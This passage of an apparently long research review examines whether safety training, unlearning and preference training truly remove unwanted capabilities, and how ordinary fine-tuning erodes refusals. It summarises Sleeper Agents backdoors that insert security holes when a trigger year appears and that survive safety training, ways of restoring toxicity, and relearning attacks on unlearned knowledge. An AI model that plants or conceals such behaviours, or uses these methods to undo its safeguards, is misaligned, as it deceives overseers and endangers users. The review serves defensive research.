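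These probes test whether a model can recognise a twist, which is easier than writing one. Jain and colleagues argue that a model has to recognise twists in order to write them, but a model that recognises them may still be unable to write them. The evidence that the models could still write twists comes from how fast they relearned the skill.

### Training a model to give wrong answers

A more aggressive approach is to train the model to get the unwanted task wrong. In the counting experiments, Jain and colleagues took models that could count the letter *a* and trained them to answer questions about the number of *a*s with the number of *b*s.

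When these models were retrained to answer correctly, they regained the old skill about as quickly as models did after ordinary fine-tuning. They also regained it faster than a model that had only ever counted *b* could learn it, even though that model had the advantage of never having learned to give wrong answers about *a*. Probes could still recover the number of *a*s in most settings. As in the main experiments, probe accuracy dropped mainly at the medium learning rate in models that had seen little of *b* in pretraining.

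A model that has to avoid the right answer might need to work it out first, which would preserve the skill. That can't fully explain this result, since the model could count the *b*s without counting any *a*s. It seems to have kept counting *a*s even where the task no longer required it.

### Toxic text and hidden triggers

Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, can also leave an unwanted capability in place. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) first found vectors in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 medium (about 355 million parameters) that make insults and swearing more likely. They then used direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training, to make the model less toxic.

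Training roughly halved the toxicity of the model's output but left those vectors almost unchanged. Small adjustments across many layers had shifted the activations so that they triggered the vectors less. The researchers could make the model toxic again without further training by making the vectors easier to trigger. The learned change acted like a wrapper, but it was spread much more widely than the handful of neurons in the counting models, so a search for a few neurons to prune might have missed it.

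*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) studied models deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model against them. The hidden behaviour could survive all three and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

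This is strong evidence of persistence, because the right date in the prompt was enough to produce the behaviour. It doesn't show how often such behaviour would arise by accident. The safety training also left out the real trigger, so it provided little training signal to change how the models responded to that trigger.

### Whether unlearned knowledge comes back

Unlearning methods target the unwanted material itself. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the usual update:

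$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\, g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the text to be forgotten, called the forget set. Each step makes that text less likely. Many methods add a second term to the loss that protects other text, the retain set.

When Deeb and Roger applied their held-out test to facts from pretraining, retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, far more than guessing would give. They also warn that testing on facts the model learned in an extra round of fine-tuning can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

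Xu and colleagues found that a model can pass several tests of removal while its knowledge remains easy to bring back. They used gradient ascent to process 100 unlearning requests in a row on Yi-6B, an open 6-billion-parameter model. At a learning rate of 0.000006, accuracy on the forget set of research abstracts and computer code fell from 78.9% to zero. Rewording the prompts, adding a jailbreak, showing the model five examples from the forget set and compressing its weights to 4 bits all left accuracy at 0.03% or less. They then briefly retrained the model on each of the three kinds of text described earlier.

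| Retraining text | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| The forget set | 79.2% |
| Related text | 75.9% |
| Unrelated text | 65.7% |

The recovery after training on unrelated text is less convincing than usual, because at nearby learning rates the same procedure ruined accuracy on text the model was supposed to keep. Some of the 65.7% may come from a general ability to predict scientific prose and code. Testing a control model that had never seen the forget set would show how much.

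Unlearned knowledge can return when a developer tries to remove something else. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, used gradient ascent to remove three school subjects from Llama-2-7B, one after another. Unlearning biology lowered accuracy on biology questions from 64.0% to 36.3%. Biology accuracy then rose to 41.1% after the model unlearned chemistry and to 44.7% after it unlearned physics. In most layers, the gradients for unlearning biology and chemistry pointed in partly opposite directions, so removing one subject partly undid the removal of the other.

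### Does a larger learning rate remove more?

If small learning rates leave unwanted capabilities intact, larger ones should remove them. Xu and colleagues repeated their 100 unlearning requests on Yi-6B at several learning rates. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent after unlearning, then after retraining on the forget set.

| Learning rate | Forget set | Retain set | Common-sense questions | School mathematics |
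|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 78.9 | 65.5 | 73.1 | 39.6 |
| 0.000003 | 16.8 / 80.8 | 14.4 / 65.2 | 69.5 / 73.4 | 12.3 / 39.9 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 / 80.0 | 6.2 / 64.9 | 19.6 / 70.2 | 0.0 / 39.9 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 / 2.1 | 0.0 / 1.8 | 19.3 / 19.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

At the highest rate, the model recovered neither the forgotten text nor its other capabilities. The common-sense test offers five options, so guessing would score about 20%. At the two lower rates, the damage was severe but almost entirely reversible. Other models of 3 to 14 billion parameters showed the same contrast. Qwen3-14B recovered to 77.0% on the forget set after unlearning at a rate of 0.000005, but only to 4.5% after unlearning at 0.00006, when its accuracy on the retain set was 1.3%.

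Even for a single unlearning request, raising the learning rate reduced accuracy on the retain set as well as the forget set. Doubling the rate from 0.000003 to 0.000006 lowered accuracy after unlearning from 65.4% to 58.2% on the forget set and from 54.0% to 49.5% on the retain set.

Step size seems to matter apart from how far it lets the weights move in total. Xu and colleagues also ran six requests at a learning rate of 0.00003. If every request takes the same number of steps, the maximum distance the weights can move is 40% lower than for 100 requests at 0.000003. Yet after retraining, the six-request model reached only 70.5% on the forget set and 18.4% in mathematics. The retraining may have caused part of this loss. When they used a different unlearning method, negative preference optimization (NPO), with the same rate and number of requests, accuracy in mathematics fell from 24.7%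 to 2.0% during retraining.

The internal activations help distinguish suppression from destruction. Xu and colleagues take the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most at each layer and measure how far the average activation has moved in that plane. Averaged over $L$ layers, the distance is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\|\,p_i^{\text{new}} - p_i^{\text{orig}}\,\big\|,$$

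where $p_i$ is the position of the average activation at layer $i$. Gradient ascent took Llama-3-8B-Instruct to roughly zero accuracy on the forget set at both 0.000003 and 0.00006. The distance was 1.8 at the lower rate and 33.9 at the higher one, and retraining restored accuracy to 73.2% and 0.2%. A small distance doesn't guarantee recovery, however. After NPO at the higher rate, the distance was only 1.3, but retraining brought the same model back to just 43.6%.

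Larger learning rates were more selective with some newer unlearning methods. The table shows Yi-6B's accuracy after retraining, first on the forget set and then on the retain set.

| Method | How it unlearns | Rate 0.000003 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Pushes activations towards random targets | 79.8 / 64.6 | 45.5 / 56.8 |
| UnDIAL | Trains the model on adjusted versions of its own predictions | 79.5 / 65.1 | 61.3 / 60.2 |
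| AltPO | Trains the model to prefer alternative answers | 77.6 / 63.5 | 52.4 / 58.7 |
| PDU | Balances forgetting against a limit on other damage | 74.8 / 61.7 | 41.2 / 54.9 |

With PDU at the higher rate, the model ended up 37.7 points below its original accuracy on the forget set and 10.6 points below on the retain set. That is progress towards lasting removal without ruining the model. But before retraining, all four methods at this rate left accuracy on the retain set between 4.8% and 18.4%, so a developer would have had to repair the model before anyone could use it. The results also don't cover mathematics or common sense, which gradient ascent badly damaged.

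Restricting which weights change can make unlearning work even at a small learning rate. Xu and colleagues combined gradient ascent and a loss that protects the retain set with WAGLE, which updates only the most influential weights. At a rate of 0.000003, this lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the forget set from 76.4% to 42.6%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it to only 49.8%. Accuracy on the retain set ended about seven points below the original. Retraining on unrelated text is a weak test, because retraining on the forget set itself generally restores much more. The researchers call the result only "seemingly irreversible".

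In most of these experiments, a rate high enough to make forgetting last also did lasting harm elsewhere. The compiled counting model permanently lost its old skill at the highest rate, but it had no other skills to harm. Developers who want to keep a model useful therefore have good reason to use low rates. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the lowest rate that still met their target for forgetting, because higher rates often destroyed other knowledge. The results above suggest that this choice also makes it more likely that the forgotten knowledge can return.

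### Suppressing the units that hide knowledge

Yang and colleagues looked inside unlearned models to see whether the knowledge had gone or something was blocking it. For each neuron, by which they mean a single number in the model's activations, they estimate its influence on the right answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h},$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation. A positive value means that the neuron makes the right answer more likely, and a negative value means the opposite.

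Suppose neurons with a total influence of +0.6 support an answer. Unlearning could erase the fact by reducing this influence to zero, or hide it by leaving the +0.6 in place and adding new influences of −0.6. Both give the same output, but if the fact is only hidden, later training that disturbs the new influences can bring the answer back. In experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, most common unlearning methods strengthened negative influences much more than they weakened positive ones.

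Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to an existing unlearning loss whenever a negative influence changes from one step to the next, which leaves reducing the positive influences as the easier way to forget. They tested it on facts about celebrities, using two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters. The table gives three percentages. The first is accuracy on facts the model was supposed to keep. The second shows how many forgotten facts came back after retraining on a tenth of the forget set, scored on the rest of that set. The third shows how many came back after retraining on ordinary instructions.

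| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning (kept facts only) | 89.2 | 74.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 58.4 / 68.4 / 16.7 | 36.2 / 52.6 / 63.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 81.0 / 48.1 / 33.3 | 62.1 / 27.8 / 23.3 |
| NPO | 77.6 / 18.3 / 18.6 | 72.6 / 23.3 / 18.2 |
| SSIUU | 84.7 / 14.8 / 13.3 | 75.9 / 4.8 / 13.0 |

SSIUU did best in every column, but the lowest recovery scores are hard to interpret. Each question had three options, so a model that knew nothing would get about 33% right by guessing. The researchers scored only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so every method started at zero. If retraining changed the model's guesses without restoring any knowledge, its score would still rise towards 33%. A score of 68% therefore shows that knowledge came back, but a score of 18% could come from guessing, and a score of 5% doesn't prove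 that the knowledge is gone.

The intermediate layers of the Llama model give clearer evidence. Yang and colleagues passed activations from these layers directly through the model's output layer and checked how often the result ranked the right answer above a random wrong one. A model without the relevant knowledge should do so half the time. After gradient ascent with a retain set, some later layers did so only about 20% of the time, so the model still encoded which answer was right and was suppressing it. After SSIUU, the figure was close to 50%.

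SSIUU's advantage was smaller on a set of invented authors. Retraining on a tenth of the forget set raised the score for overlap with the forgotten answers from 17.8 to 31.8 for SSIUU, and from 19.3 to 45.4 for gradient ascent with a retain set. After retraining on ordinary instructions, SSIUU was no better than the best of the other methods.

### Projecting information out of the activations

Wu and colleagues leave the original weights alone and insert an extra operation after selected layers. It multiplies the activation $x$ by a projection matrix

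$$P = I - Q^{\top}Q,$$

where the rows of $Q$ are directions that carry the unwanted information. If $x = (3, 4)$ and the unwanted direction is $(1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. Later layers can't work out from this that the first number was 3. Projecting again changes nothing, and further projections for other subjects don't restore what the first one removed.

To choose the directions, the method takes activations from questions about the unwanted subject and removes any part they share with activations from questions the model should still answer. It then trains $Q$ further, adjusting only about 100,000 numbers in total. After Llama-2-7B had unlearned four science subjects in turn, the projection method scored 0.905 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention, compared with 0.785 for the best alternative. After five epochs of retraining on related biology questions, accuracy on the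 forgotten biology questions was 38.3% with the projection method and at least 50.6% with the others.

The projection can't be reversed, but it affects only the activations that pass through it. The weights in earlier layers may still encode the knowledge, and someone with full access to the model could remove the projection. The method is therefore better suited to models that users can access only through a company's service.

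### Keeping the capability out from the start

Leaving material out of pretraining is the surest way to keep a capability out of a model, but it slows later learning without preventing it. In the story experiment, the control model was pretrained without twists and still learned to write them later, though more slowly than the models that had only stopped writing them.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. This was more than ten times better than existing post-training safeguards, with no observed loss of unrelated capabilities. The models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it, so filtering doesn't protect a model that can search for documents.

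Filtering requires a developer to know before pretraining what to leave out. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can be used after pretraining. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher has gone through unlearning, its outputs no longer show the unwanted capability. A student that starts from random weights is then unlikely to learn that capability, even if the teacher still has it internally.

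The student starts as a copy of the unlearned model with noise added, so it does not have to be trained from scratch. More noise makes the removal more robust but increases the compute needed to train the student. At the strongest setting, on artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the student resisted relearning as well as a model pretrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. Training it took 60% to 80% of the compute used for that pretraining, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes, and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

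## How later fine-tuning weakens safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. If this training makes only a small change on top of intact capabilities, as the wrapper view suggests, later fine-tuning for a harmless purpose could undo the refusals but leave the capabilities. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* supports the premise with its finding that three kinds of safety training changed the weights of the model's feed-forward layers very little.

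### Harmless data at the recommended rate

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the prediction in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on ordinary instructions and answers, using the officially recommended learning rate of 0.00002 and batch size of 128. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses that received the most harmful rating before and after fine-tuning.

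| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions) | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly (instructions) | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | 0% → 18.8% | – |

Fine-tuning weakened safety training even when it followed the official recipe. When Qi and colleagues changed the recipe, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful responses. Customers of the GPT-3.5 service could not lower the learning rate because they controlled only the number of epochs.

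### Ten times the learning rate

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, compared two learning rates on more specific tasks. They trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) for three models on seven tasks, including school mathematics, medical questions, coding and translation. Raising the rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 made all three models give more unsafe answers to harmful requests after most tasks. It also usually improved accuracy on the task, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would tend to choose the higher rate.

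For LoRA, a learning rate of 0.0002 is ordinary and 0.00002 is very cautious. The models trained at the lower rate may have kept more of their refusals partly because they learned less. The same objection applies to the evidence on general abilities.

Mistral-7B lost much of the little safety it had, even at the lower learning rate. Before fine-tuning, it gave unsafe answers to 65.5% of the requests in one benchmark, compared with 12.8% for Llama-3-8B and 9.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

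Llama Guard 3, the program that judged these answers, can rate a model's answers unsafe when the model has only lost the ability to answer properly. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions and found that some then replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard rated many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no help in doing harm. For one Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the share of answers rated unsafe rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after training on science questions.

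Three of the *DataRx* tasks also have fixed answer options, but this error probably doesn't explain the main result. At the higher rate, Llama-3-8B gave more unsafe answers after training on school mathematics (31.0%) and coding (28.5%) than after any of the three multiple-choice tasks (14.9% to 21.4%).

The choice of test can even change the direction of the result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that after Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on school mathematics, it scored as safer on one benchmark and less safe on another. They also cite *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), which found that minor changes, such as how much randomness the model uses when it writes, substantially affected safety scores. A gap of a few points between two studies is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in safety.

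### What a hundred harmless examples can do

Some losses are far too large for such errors to explain. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of two chat models on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. Each cell below shows three percentages, measured before fine-tuning, after 100 examples and after 5,000.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
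|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 6.2 / 75.4 / 71.2 | 7.3 / 63.6 / 57.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.6 / 55.0 / 28.0 | 74.3 / 69.7 / 50.6 |
| Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 83.7 / 75.3 / 72.6 | 85.9 / 85.2 / 77.5 |

The Qwen model fits the prediction well. After 100 examples it had stopped refusing most harmful requests, but its reading comprehension had barely changed and its general knowledge score had dropped by less than five points. The Llama model's capabilities did not stay intact. It lost nearly 14 points on MMLU, and after 5,000 examples it scored only three points above guessing.

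Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. Guo and colleagues trained additional versions of both models on either 256 or about 10,000 safety examples until those versions gave no unsafe answers in the test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, they gave unsafe answers to between 60% and 86% of the requests.

The main experiments used a learning rate of 0.00005 and did not compare it with lower rates. The same rate heavily damaged general abilities in several of the experiments described earlier. The results show how quickly a model can lose its refusals, but not whether it would lose them at a lower rate.

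Guo and colleagues also looked for signs that the refusals had survived inside the models. They used the Llama model's output layer to read its earlier layers, as Yang and colleagues did with unlearned models, and compared the scores of words that begin a refusal with those of words that begin a helpful answer. After fine-tuning, the scores of the refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those of the helpful words rose more.

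They then copied the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the point where the answer begins, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. This is weak evidence of where in the network the damage lay, because the final activation almost entirely determines the next word. Copying it would restore most of the preference even if the damage were in earlier layers.

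The behavioural evidence is more useful. Ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Like the ten refusals in Zheng and colleagues' test, these examples may have retaught safety instead of restoring it. Starting each reply with an apology avoids that doubt because it involves no training. It reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of the Llama model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. Even a model without safety training might continue an apology with a refusal, so testing one as a control would strengthen this evidence. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* finds that fine-tuning largely preserves the shape of the loss on harmful content, and similarly concludes that safety behaviours are shifted to less influential parts of the model rather than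 erased.

### Poor settings or conflicting gradients?

Researchers disagree about whether careful training can avoid the loss of safety. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss to poor training settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches that contribute to each update. Better settings reduced unsafe answers from 16.0% to 4.6%. At a learning rate of 0.00005, unsafe answers stayed high regardless of training length, but at 0.00002, more epochs lowered them from 15.6% to 8.6%.

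The models in these runs still scored about as well on a general instruction-following test. That is weak evidence that they had learned as much from the new data, because a chat model can follow instructions before fine-tuning. Better settings also left more unsafe answers in two other models, 13.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and 18.3% in a Phi-3 model.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, argue that fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the data are harmless, because each update for the task tends to move the model a little further from its safe behaviour. They compared the gradient that improves task performance with the gradient that preserves refusals, and report that the two are often negatively correlated.

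Their results over longer training fit this account. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of harmful requests. This rose to 28.5% after five epochs of learning to write database queries and 45.0% after twenty. Training on school mathematics raised the figure less, to 14.5% after twenty epochs. But longer training doesn't always make models less safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used LoRA, and found that safety generally worsened in the first two epochs and then improved.

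Some arithmetic shows how both sides could be partly right. Under the plain update rule, one step on the task changes the safety loss by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{safe}}^{\top} g_{\text{task}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_{\text{task}}^{\top} H_{\text{safe}}\, g_{\text{task}},$$

where $g_{\text{safe}}$ and $g_{\text{task}}$ are the two gradients and $H_{\text{safe}}$ describes the curvature of the safety loss. When the gradients conflict, their product is negative and the first term raises the safety loss. As in Lin and colleagues' bound on forgetting, smaller steps reduce only the second term once the model has taken enough of them to learn the same amount.

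Suppose the product of the gradients is −0.2 and the curvature factor $g_{\text{task}}^{\top} H_{\text{safe}}\, g_{\text{task}}$ is 40. A step at a rate of 0.01 raises the safety loss by 0.002 + 0.002 = 0.004. Two steps at 0.005 raise it by 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003. Splitting the update into even smaller steps can't bring the total below 0.002. The details differ with Adam, but the example suggests a test that could settle the dispute. Researchers could train models to the same task accuracy at ever lower rates and see whether the loss of refusals approaches zero or levels off above it.

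Guo and colleagues also tested the conflict explanation by comparing each Alpaca example's gradient with the gradient from training on harmful answers. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety. Unsafe answers rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. When they ranked the examples by a different method, the figure was 66.7%. In one of the model versions with extra safety training, the examples ranked as least conflicting damaged safety slightly more than random ones.

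They conclude that conflict affects how severe the loss is but isn't needed to cause it. Their test can't fully rule out conflict as a cause, because even the least conflicting examples in Alpaca may conflict somewhat with safety, and the gradients change as the model learns.

Kim and colleagues provide better evidence that refusals are fragile even without a conflict between fine-tuning and safety. They added random noise, which isn't directed against safety, to the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, while its ability to follow instructions declined only slowly as the noise increased. This suggests that any sufficiently large disturbance to the weights can break refusals before it breaks general abilities, and that a smaller disturbance would be enough if the gradients conflicted with safety.

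The choice of fine-tuning data can also affect how much safety a model loses. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on another set of harmless instructions, Orca, at most 0.2% of the model's answers were unsafe. The learning rate alone therefore doesn't determine how many refusals a model loses. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory in which a model can improve on a task only so far without losing safety, and that limit depends partly on how similar the data are.

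### Lower rates and other defences

Methods from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, offer alternatives to a lower rate. Rehearsal is replay with safety examples. Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) uses such examples to correct each update. If the task gradient $g$ conflicts with the average gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ on the old examples, A-GEM replaces it with

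$$g' = g - \frac{g^{\top} g_{\text{ref}}}{\|g_{\text{ref}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{ref}}.$$

If $g = (3, -1)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (0, 1)$, the corrected gradient is $(3, 0)$. The model still learns the task but no longer moves directly against safety.

Kim and colleagues compared A-GEM, well-chosen training settings, and their own method, which keeps a running average of the weights during training, on three models fine-tuned on Dolly. Each cell gives the percentage of unsafe answers to plain harmful requests, the percentage of unsafe answers to jailbreaks, and a score for handling harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. Lower is better for the first two numbers, and higher is better for the third.

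| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 16.0 / 57.5 / 80.5 | 63.5 / 83.1 / 88.6 | 49.0 / 80.0 / 82.9 |
| Best settings | 4.6 / 48.9 / 74.8 | 13.3 / 66.7 / 80.0 | 18.3 / 65.7 / 77.6 |
| A-GEM | 0.6 / 43.9 / 67.6 | 2.5 / 54.5 / 78.6 | 4.6 / 49.5 / 76.7 |
| Averaged weights | 2.5 / 37.3 / 80.0 | 3.1 / 70.6 / 87.6 | 1.5 / 49.4 / 78.6 |

Better settings prevented many unsafe answers to plain requests but far fewer to jailbreaks. A-GEM protected refusals better in every model, but the models handled harmless requests even less well. It also needs safety examples, while lowering the learning rate does not. Rehearsal used safety examples too, but Llama-2 still gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of plain requests, about the same as with the best settings, so the examples alone don't explain A-GEM's advantage.

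An ordinary penalty on the distance from the original weights did little to reduce unsafe answers. They fell from 16.0% to 14.4% on Dolly and stayed at 18.5% on Alpaca. The penalty also made the model worse at following instructions. Limiting weight changes equally in every direction seems to restrict learning more than it protects refusals.

The averaged weights kept the best balance overall, but the explanation for this is doubtful. The method updates the average by

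$$\bar\theta_t = \beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after step $t$. Kim and colleagues say that the average retains safety knowledge from the original model. In their test of different values, $\beta = 0.25$ gave the best trade-off. With that value, the original weights contribute only $0.25^{10}$, or about a millionth, after ten steps. Either the software did something other than the formula, or the benefit came from smoothing out the last few updates.

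Adaptive methods restrict only the changes that seem to threaten safety. Zhang, Ma and colleagues designed one that estimates the main safety directions from as little as a single example and removes the part of each task gradient that conflicts with them. They report that it recovers nearly all of the model's original safety while maintaining task performance. *AsFT* penalises movement away from the direction that separates a safety-trained model's weights from those of a counterpart without safety training.

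These methods respond to a weakness in simpler defences, which add a safety loss with a fixed weight. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that the best weight for one task could be poor for another. Protection also weakened with longer training. With the strongest existing defence they tested, the share of unsafe answers from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 10.8% after five epochs of database training to 25.0% after twenty. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) criticises the use of averages because a good average can hide serious failures on some prompts. Its method limits how often safety gets worse, and it reports better task performance and fewer such failures than with standard weighting.

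Restricting updates can also lower accuracy without improving safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts a finished LoRA update to fit the safety direction. On school mathematics, it cut Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. On harder science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA model was about four percentage points less accurate than ordinary LoRA and gave more unsafe answers (6.7% compared with 3.6%).

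In experiments by Guo and colleagues, LoRA alone protected refusals only when there was little training. After LoRA training on 100 examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of requests, compared with 75.4% after full fine-tuning. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, the rate was 44.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Adding safety examples to the task data is simpler than changing the updates, but it matters a great deal which examples are added. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples. Their selection method uses the model's internal activations to compare its own answer to a harmful request with the refusal in the dataset, and picks the examples where the two differ most. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers across the seven tasks.

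| Added safety data | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random examples | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, selected examples | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random examples | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, selected examples | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

Random examples from BeaverTails made the models much less safe, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute to noisy data. Their method does better partly because it considers only examples in which the response is a refusal. Another method that kept only refusals, but chose them evenly across types of harm, brought Llama-3-8B to 27.9% with BeaverTails. Selecting the examples the model most needed accounts for the further drop to 13.7%. These gains came with little loss of task accuracy, but when Zhang, Zhou and colleagues varied the amount of safety data, the safer models generally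 also refused more harmless requests.
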